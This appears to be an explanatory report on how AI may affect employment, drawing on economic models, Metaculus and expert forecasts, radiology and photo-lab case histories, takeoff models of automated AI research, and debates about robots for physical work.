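Similar reasoning applies to the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so each is a "weak link" that can limit total output. Even if output of every other task were unlimited, the one remaining task would still limit the total. For example, a studio with a machine that edits films instantly can still release only as many as its directors can approve.

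Jones and Tonetti used this model to study US growth since 1950. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output beyond what more workers and machines would explain) up to 2023 would not have happened. Faster machines helped mainly when businesses used them for more kinds of work. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks became automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

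If AI continues the historical pattern, the simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives a reason for the slow pace. Computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation) extremely fast, but people still decide which matrices to invert and which hypotheses to test.

### Employers can redraw the job

The models above treat the set of tasks in a job as fixed, but employers can change it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who classifies images and also advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital could combine the advisory work with supervising the AI in one broad role, or give the two tasks to separate specialists. Gans argues that this choice can make a skill that had no effect on pay before AI the main source of pay afterwards, and can make the skill that used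 to earn a high salary worthless.

*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the cost of passing work between people and machines. In the paper's model, companies can let AI do several consecutive steps as an unbroken "chain". A company may give AI a step that a person would do better, because stopping the chain to involve the person would cost more than the drop in quality. Being better than AI at a task therefore protects a worker less if the task is in the middle of a chain.

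Employment in an occupation can also fall even when machines can't do the whole job, because companies can give the remaining tasks to people in other jobs. A podcast producer might use AI for the rough cut and take over the editor's work with guests and sponsors, so that the company no longer needs an editor.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with unusual cases and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the part that requires the most expertise, more people qualify, and employment may rise while pay falls.

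### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, US regulators have approved more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology, and some detect injuries or diseases more accurately than human specialists. Yet the number of radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. Vacancy rates are close to a record high. @IT reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has grown by 55%.

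Hinton was partly right about what the software could do, but wrong that it would replace radiologists. Reading images is a central task in radiology, but radiologists also discuss findings with other doctors, handle unusual cases and help decide on treatment. AI mostly takes over routine pattern recognition, which leaves radiologists more time for their other work, as the O-ring model predicts.

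Other explanations also fit the figures. Pay and staff numbers both rose, so hospitals must have wanted more of radiologists' work. A shortage of trained people alone could have raised pay but not numbers. But an ageing population that needs more scans could have increased demand without any AI. Comparing hospitals that adopted the software early with similar ones that adopted it late would test the O-ring explanation better than national totals do.

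The law can also preserve a job, even if machines become better at every part of it. West (2025) points out in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that patients may not legally use AI in place of a human radiologist. Nobody needs a licence to edit videos, and Nathan Metzger, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers*, thinks software developers have virtually no chance of legal protection. Radiology shows that employment in a job can grow while machines learn its best-known task, but it is weak evidence that the same will happen for video editors or programmers.

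### A job that halved in five years

By contrast, the number of photographic process workers in the United States, who develop film and make prints, fell by half between 2010 and 2015, according to Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster for Metaculus. That is about 13% a year. Molgaard uses the example to show that jobs disappear slowly, because the number fell only by half even though the technology behind the job was already more or less obsolete.

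Digital cameras made developing film unnecessary, so every task in photo lab workers' jobs lost its value at once, including any that machines couldn't do. A forecaster who had asked when a robot could run a photo lab would have missed the decline. Radiologists could shift to other tasks because patients still needed a diagnosis, but photo labs had no customers for the remaining work. Video editors would face the same problem if advertisers generated their commercials instead of filming them.

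Employment can also fall when customers still want the product. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to watch them. That employee handles more sales than a cashier did, but easier payment doesn't make people buy four times as many groceries. Similarly, mechanical looms sharply reduced the wages and number of handloom weavers in the early 19th century.

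### Employment forecasts by occupation

Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub collects forecasts of how many people will hold particular jobs in the United States. The table shows the median forecasts on December 5, 2026, as changes from 2025. The last column gives the middle half of the combined forecast for 2035.

| Occupation | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
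| Engineers | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% |
| Physicians | +2.1% | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% |
| School teachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% |
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

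Metaculus averages the three lowest occupation forecasts and, separately, the three highest. On average, forecasters expect the most vulnerable jobs to shrink by 9.6% by 2035 and the least vulnerable to grow by 6.9%, compared with −17.2% and +4.6% in the first round of forecasts. They have become less pessimistic about the most vulnerable jobs, even though many forecast dates for AI's abilities moved earlier during 2026.

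Most of the forecast dates for an Automated Coder fall before 2031, yet even at the pessimistic end of the middle half of Metaculus forecasts, the number of software developers with jobs in 2035 is more than two-thirds of today's. Some Metaculus forecasters may expect slower technical progress than AI Futures does. Others distinguish what AI can do from how many jobs it will eliminate. Adonis da Silva, for example, thinks AI could plausibly be "awesome" at software development within two years without eliminating most of the jobs. Metaculus forecasters also expect developers' median hourly wage to rise by 9.7% by 2035, compared with 3% for all employees. This combination of fewer jobs and higher pay resembles what Autor and Thompson describe for accounting clerks.

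AI accounts for only part of the forecast decline. Metaculus also asked forecasters what would happen if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, and their median forecast was that total employment would rise 0.7% by 2035. Further AI progress therefore accounts for a difference of about three percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a rise of 3.5%, after a rise of 10.9% in the previous decade.

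"Exposure" scores measure how much of a job overlaps with what AI can do, but forecasters sometimes reach different conclusions about which jobs will decline. Teachers score high because much of their work involves language, but Metaculus forecasters expect only a mild decline, since parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. The forecasters also expect robots to start displacing more warehouse workers by 2035, even though these workers score low because their work is physical. Scores based on today's chatbots don't account for a preference for human teachers or future progress in robotics.

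Employers expect larger changes in some computer jobs. Gulf News' *Will your job survive the next 5 years?* reports on a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies. These employers expect 22% fewer web developers and 16% fewer software testers by 2032, but also eight million more nurses and a net gain of 89 million jobs worldwide.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

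*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, more clearly separates what AI can do from whether people keep their jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030 and asked what would happen to the economy at each level. AI counted as able to do something only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

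In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and can do all the work of freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. In the "slow" scenario, the median forecast was a fall to 59.2%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people in today's adult population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

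Most adults would thus still be working or looking for work 20 years after machines had overtaken people at most tasks. The economists were far from certain, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050. To explain why economic growth would change so little, the economists often cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Most US workers don't yet use AI daily. Metaculus put the share who do at 15% in May 2026 and forecasts 52% in 2030 and 67% in 2035.

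Respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. Someone who gave it only a 14% chance could easily have imagined a somewhat better version of current AI instead, just as some AI researchers may have read "every task" too narrowly. Economists' forecasts also barely distinguished between desk jobs and other work. They expected the white-collar share of the labour force to stay near 20% in the rapid scenario, while superforecasters expected it to fall to 16% by 2050.

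Karger and colleagues also asked about 43 groups of occupations, and each person ranked ten of them. Most economists expected growth by 2030 in health care and personal services and a decline among clerks and machine operators. Their answers had no visible relationship to the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The samples for each occupation were small, but the result is another reason not to read exposure scores as forecasts of job losses.

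Experts disagreed about the long-term economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they disagreed about how fast the technology would progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute to weak links, which economists consider a serious limit on growth. Better forecasts of what machines will be able to do would therefore leave much of the disagreement about employment unresolved.

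### Evidence from young workers

Employers can reduce the number of people in a job without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners, so the first effects of AI may appear among young people. In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers since generative AI spread. According to Tawil, the estimated fall was 16% in a November 2025 version of the study. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little.

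The pattern fits the bottleneck argument, because beginners often do the routine work that AI does well, while experienced staff decide what to do and check the results. Karger and colleagues note that pay in the exposed jobs rose as employment fell, as it would if companies relied on fewer, more experienced people.

Other studies cast doubt on whether AI caused the fall. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark that was not closely connected to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were responsible, the companies that used it should have cut back most, unless the others were holding off hiring because they expected to use it soon. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. Davis found in 2026 that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI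 had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

The fall among young workers looks real, since it appears in two countries, but the Danish result makes it hard to attribute the fall to AI with confidence. Metaculus forecasters nevertheless expect unemployment among new graduates to reach 10.5% by 2035, more than double its 2025 level.

### Why the bottlenecks may not last

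People keep a job with a bottleneck task only until machines can do that task too. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which tasks depend on one another and AI improves as it gathers data. In the model, machines still eventually take over every task. The tasks with the least data hold back the rest, so they attract investment, and machines improve at them about as fast as at the others. This result assumes that more data can always make machines more productive, and the model doesn't predict when the takeover would happen.

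Rising pay doesn't prove that a job is safe. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers receive nearly all the early gains from automation, but wages later peak and fall. Before that peak, a radiologist's salary could look the same as it would if people were always going to be needed.

Average pay can be misleading even after the peak. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a 2026 paper, shows that workers' total income can collapse while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If 99 of every 100 radiologists lost their jobs, the one still working might earn more than any radiologist does today. Radiologists' total income is the better measure, and it is currently growing quickly.

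The bottlenecks in existing companies may also never need automating, because new companies can design their work without them. Some warehouses abroad already run around the clock with very few people, in buildings designed for machines. A new video studio could likewise offer a fixed set of styles and one automated round of changes at a very low price. It would not need to automate an editor's skill with difficult clients, because it would leave those clients to its competitors.

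Tawil notes that competition from such "AI-first" businesses could speed up layoffs elsewhere. Molgaard also expects them to appear in many industries, but thinks they will take several years to displace the old ones. The new businesses need to win customers, raise money and earn trust, and better AI helps only partly with that. Some evidence of the change should appear in the headcounts of large companies before it appears in the figures for any one occupation. Metaculus forecasts that 46 of the 500 largest US companies by revenue will have fewer than 5,000 employees in 2030, and 56 in 2035.

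## Once one demanding job is automated, how soon would the rest follow?

If AI could completely replace a software engineer or a staff video editor, it might soon be able to do other office jobs too. It might be able to learn any job the way a new employee does, or it might speed up AI research so much that the remaining obstacles were soon overcome. The AI Futures forecasters, who base their forecast mainly on faster research, think AI may be able to do all white-collar work within months of replacing AI researchers. Critics expect it to take much longer because of shortages of computing power and data. Physical work would probably take longer still, because it also needs robots that are skilful, durable and cheap.

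### An AI that learns like an employee

A new employee becomes useful by asking questions, making mistakes and remembering the corrections. An AI that could learn one job this way could probably learn others, because the method isn't specific to any job. In December 2025, Patel argued that such an AI would also have an advantage over people because it could copy its experience to other AI systems, while an accountant can pass on experience only by slowly teaching someone else. A thousand copies could work in a thousand companies and merge what they had learned, so that each started the next day with the experience of all of them. Patel expected AI of this kind within one or two decades.

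He thought AI companies would release a first version of on-the-job learning in 2026, but might need another five to ten years to match how well people learn on the job. He also expected diminishing returns from pooling what copies of an AI learn. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, while the millionth would rarely meet anything new. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, on-the-job learning in August 2026 still depended on stored text files, which software adds to the AI's input when they seem relevant. This method is clumsy and can bring in unrelated details, so Claude might, for example, end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how it bears on the user's job search.

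Patel also made a stronger claim, that automating even one job requires a general learner rather than a model trained in a fixed set of skills. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel's objection was that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the next laboratory would need its own training run, and that workers do a hundred such tasks a day, from a list that keeps changing.

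If that is right, the dates for automating one demanding job and all cognitive jobs are close together because the first date is late. Developers wouldn't automate the biologist's desk work in 2028 and the lawyer's in 2045, since both would depend on the same advance.

Patel doubted that AI models would soon be able to learn on the job, because the companies developing them were still paying suppliers to create exercises that teach specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A model that could learn on the job wouldn't need those exercises. He saw the same problem in robotics. A person can do useful work by remotely operating one of today's robots after very little practice, so he thought the main obstacle was how robots learn. To teach a robot to pick up dishes, developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes.

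The companies' spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Teaching a common skill once costs less than having each copy of a model learn it separately at each company, and Patel accepts this for tools like browsers. A company that expected a general learner in three years would also want to sell a spreadsheet agent in the meantime.

### Training for one job at a time

The alternative is to automate jobs one after another by building training environments for each. An environment is a simulated workplace with realistic tasks and a way to score the results. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to work at Epoch AI, co-founded Mechanize to build these environments. If this approach works, an AI can replace most software engineers before anyone works out how to make it learn like a person.

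The gap between the dates would then depend on how much training for one job helps with the next. The leading AI companies are betting that it helps a lot, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026. They hope that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will teach models general skills, such as working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model might then learn on the job without any change to its weights. Employees often take six months to become worth their pay, and a model that could keep six months of work in its context window (the text and images it can consider at once) might learn the same lessons by looking back at that work.

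So far, AI models' skills have carried over from one kind of work to another less than they would need to for other jobs to follow quickly. Pathways AI reports that major efforts to make reinforcement learning generalize to work that is hard to check seem to have had little success. Even within software engineering, models had worse judgment than an intern in many areas.

Training for each skill is also expensive. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel describes job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files so that AI can learn from the examples. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A company can spread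 the cost of training over billions of uses, so it may be worth paying to automate accounting or programming, but the cost is harder to justify for an occupation with 2,000 workers.

If each of the 830 occupations in the US statistics needed its own training programme, developers who completed 50 a year would need almost 17 years. If they completed 20 in the first year and doubled the number every year, they would finish in the sixth. So even job-by-job training could bring the dates fairly close together if AI learned to build the training environments.

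The two views also imply different standards for "fully automating" a job. Under job-by-job training, the AI has to master the tasks that most employers share, and each employer has to write down the rest, simplify it or give it to other staff. In Patel's view, the AI has to learn the rest by itself. An employer whose AI had replaced its accountants could test which kind it had by moving it to the purchasing department without further training. A general learner would become useful after some months of corrections, while an AI trained only for accounting would keep making the same mistakes.

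### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

AI companies could train AI specifically for AI research, then use millions of copies to find the learning methods that AI still lacks. Automating AI research could therefore speed up the automation of other jobs even if the first AI researchers can't learn the way humans do. Kokotajlo made this kind of argument in his reply to Patel, saying he expected on-the-job learning to follow soon after automated coding.

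In December 2025, Patel found this idea very implausible, comparing it to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. Researchers had been looking for such methods for most of a century, and he doubted that AI without a child's ability to learn would find them. But an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides. For example, someone who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their head can still design a calculator.

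Patel has since changed his mind, and his forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 relies on this kind of feedback. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He reached this view partly by watching AI improve at tasks with checkable results and considering what that implied for AI research.

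The best-known model of this process is in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model has three main steps:

- It assumes how much "effective compute" developers need to train AI at each level. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation doubles it.
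- It estimates how fast effective compute grows as companies spend more, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms.
- It lets AI speed up the work on chips and algorithms as it learns to do more tasks, which makes effective compute grow faster.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He gave developers about a 50% chance of crossing this gap within three years.

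Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A 10,000-fold increase, or four factors of ten, then takes four years. If feedback from AI's help raises the growth rate by half each year, effective compute grows by 1 factor of ten in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 2.25 in the third, and the same increase takes about two years and eight months. An increase of eight factors of ten would take eight years at the steady rate, but only about four with this feedback. With strong feedback, a forecaster can therefore badly underestimate how difficult the last tasks are and still be wrong about the date by only a year or two.

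The model assumes that enough effective compute will make every cognitive task possible. But if on-the-job learning needs a new idea that more compute doesn't provide, the last tasks could take much longer. The 20% starting point is also hard to observe, because no one measures what share of all cognitive tasks AI can do.

### From an Automated Coder to all cognitive work

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) covers the later part of this path in more detail, in three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste (choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them), and then improves itself at an increasing speed.

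Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, matters because an Automated Coder would make code plentiful while chips remained scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month. Faster coding would let it prepare more experiments, but not run more. If AI chose experiments that were four times as informative, the laboratory would learn four times as much from the same number.

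The forecasters estimate that the best human researchers have about four times as much taste as a median one, and they assume that the pattern continues beyond the human range. If a top researcher is three standard deviations above the median and has a multiplier of 4, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have a multiplier of 4³, or 64. No data can confirm this, because no human researcher is that far above the median. Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI's taste improves. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's August estimate was about 30% higher than Lifland's.

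Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, suggested that Claude Opus 5 was as good as human experts. But the tasks had checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about how well AI chooses new research directions, which may be where the largest gains lie.

The forecasters now expect a much shorter gap between automating one demanding job and automating the rest. In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected all cognitive work to be automated about one year after the Automated Coder, and Lifland expected it to take about three years. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to do all white-collar work (TED-AI) would exist before 2028.

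| Forecast | Earlier milestone | TED-AI | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | About one year |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | About three years |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Under a year for those above 50% |

The interval in the last row is shorter than it would be if it started from the Automated Coder. It starts from a more demanding milestone, because a company can automate coding before it automates the choice of experiments. The April figures are only differences between medians. If progress is slow, both milestones will come late and the wait between them will probably be longer too.

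Each forecaster adjusts the model's results. Lifland shortens the interval because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead corrects for the same omission by capping the interval. The cap is two years in a quarter of his simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another, and the remaining quarter have no cap. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for steps that have to happen one after another. The group had overlooked one such step until recently. A better algorithm helps only once a company has trained a new model with it, so if training takes three months, even a million AI researchers can't produce more than four generations of models a year.

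The model's record is a reason for caution in both directions. The December 2025 version forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. By November 2026, that prediction had proved too low, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't reach a strong conclusion about why. thezvi adds that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change the date of an event.

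### Would better AI speed up its own improvement?

Without more chips, progress can keep accelerating only if each software improvement makes the next one come sooner. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

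Suppose the latest doubling of efficiency took six months. If each doubling of effort brings 1.5 doublings of efficiency, the next two doublings take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress accelerates. If it brings only 0.7, they take about 8 and 11 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. Economists and AI researchers call the accelerating case a "software-only singularity". A newer, simpler model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in about a year if this case applies, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

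The calculation leaves out the chips needed for experiments. A formula that economists often use for two inputs that can partly replace each other shows how much this matters:

experiments = (½ × labourᵖ + ½ × computeᵖ)^(1/p)

All quantities are relative to today's levels. The more negative p is, the less extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. The table keeps compute fixed and uses two illustrative values of p.

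| Research labour | Experiments if p = −1 | Experiments if p = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times today's | 2.0 times | 6.0 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times |

A company with unlimited AI researchers could run either twice or 32 times as many experiments, and companies have too little experience with such extremes to know which figure is closer. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* about a world with far more talent than compute, where AI's self-improvement could fizzle out or "go vertical". He gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He considers later dates partly because of a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028.

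Patel (2025) argued that the compute used to train leading models can't keep growing at its recent pace beyond about 2030, because chips, electricity and the share of the economy that companies can spend on training are all limited. That compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, which makes a thousandfold increase in five years. After the slowdown, progress would depend mostly on better algorithms. If AI learned some jobs before then but not others, the gap between the first job and the last could be much longer than current trends suggest. But if AI can do AI research before 2030, it might find those better algorithms in time.

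Erdil and Besiroglu explained their long timelines in a 2025 interview with Patel. They argued that AI still lacked several important abilities, and that earlier advances had each depended on huge increases in compute. They also thought research alone couldn't sustain progress, which needs more chips, power, data and practical experience from the rest of the economy. Adding researchers, even brilliant ones, doesn't provide these quickly.

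Erdil's forecasts are now closer to Kokotajlo's than this history suggests. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports their estimates of the chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's is about 20% and Kokotajlo's is more than 50%, which they agreed isn't a huge difference. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

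Automation could take longer in fields where AI can't rely on data it generates itself. An AI can write a million programs and test them overnight, but reliable evidence of how a thousand patients respond to a new treatment, or how a client reacts to a lawyer's advice over five years, has to come from real cases. AI research might therefore be automated well before jobs that depend on such evidence.

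Another possibility is that AI will automate the engineering part of AI research and leave the ideas to people. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to surpass people within a few years at programming the large groups of chips that train models. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to change the nature of the models dramatically. Good ideas would become more valuable as they became easier to carry out. In that case, an Automated Coder could arrive soon without bringing the date for all cognitive work much closer.

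The best evidence that feedback has begun is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

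The finding also doesn't show that AI can do the research alone. The people METR spoke to said AI mainly assisted human researchers, though there were signs it would soon contribute more independently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that progress could accelerate further. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

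Companies might also slow down on purpose, which the AI Futures dates assume they won't. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown. But OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards its goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

Even if research speeds up sharply, people may not lose their jobs as quickly. Arvind Narayanan told a machine learning conference in 2026 that companies should take self-improving AI seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Alexander estimates only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. These claims are about adoption,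 so they are compatible with a very short gap between the date when AI could do one demanding job and the date when it could do the rest.

### Physical work

TED-AI could do every office job and still be unable to repair a boiler. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, discussed how much this delays the automation of all work. They forecast when there would be a self-sufficient AI population, which would have to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of it never happening.

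Much of the disagreement is about whether today's robots are limited by their intelligence or their hardware. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing hardware useful, and faster AI research would mean physical work is automated sooner too.

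Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics. Picking up something fragile is much harder, since the hand has to apply exactly the right force, and human hands are full of touch sensors. Robots also break down, whereas a human body can work for decades, heals when cut, and copes with a wide range of conditions. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would cost too much to repair, however intelligent it was.

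A robot might not need a hand as good as a human's, just as a driverless car can use radar and laser sensors to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. But he expects many employers to prefer specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, and to hire people to bring them parts. Automation would then cover 95% to 99% of a job and stay there for a long time.

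Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. The robots worked well when he visited a university campus six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed its expansion, because the basic hardware needed no breakthrough.

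Lee expects that producing 100 million or a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years once a good one exists. Cotra's date is compatible with similar arithmetic. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double production annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling might be enough. The two disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of this growth.

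How long robots last can matter more than how many factories make. In the tenth year of this example, factories would make about 5 million robots. If each lasted a year, about 5 million would be at work at any time. If each broke down after a week and nobody repaired it, there would be fewer than 100,000 at work.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because the demand for AI chips makes it very profitable to automate. She adds that AI may become such a good learner that it can read the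 textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. This second reply depends on the general learning ability that Patel considered missing in 2025.

Lee's thought experiment is harsher than the question about automating all work because it removes the experts overnight, whereas in practice AI could watch and question them for years while they were still doing their jobs. His doubts about scale also apply more to self-sufficiency than to full automation of labour (FAOL), since self-sufficiency requires robots to be at work in every necessary mine and power station, while FAOL requires only that automation be feasible. The years spent building 100 million robots therefore don't delay FAOL, except where mass production is needed to make them cheap. Robots' poor hands and costly repairs do delay it. FAOL is harder in one respect, because it includes jobs that an AI population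 could ignore, such as nursing and hairdressing.

Lee estimated the gap between cognitive and physical work more directly when Cotra proposed a weaker milestone, in which AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. He thought AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could cheaply do everything people do. He also thought the AI would need tens of millions of human helpers, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. For example, if a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

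Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI could avoid the need to build millions of metal robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines might take decades to develop. They disagree about how quickly an AI far more capable than the best human experts could discover radically new technology, which no one has been able to observe.

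Some of the evidence could come soon. Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Cotra would like someone to map every step of AI's supply chain and track how many people it still needs. She guesses the number is now tens of millions. Lee would watch the number, price and repair costs of humanoid robots. If factories keep adding specialised machines but buy few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will keep the last few per cent of the work.
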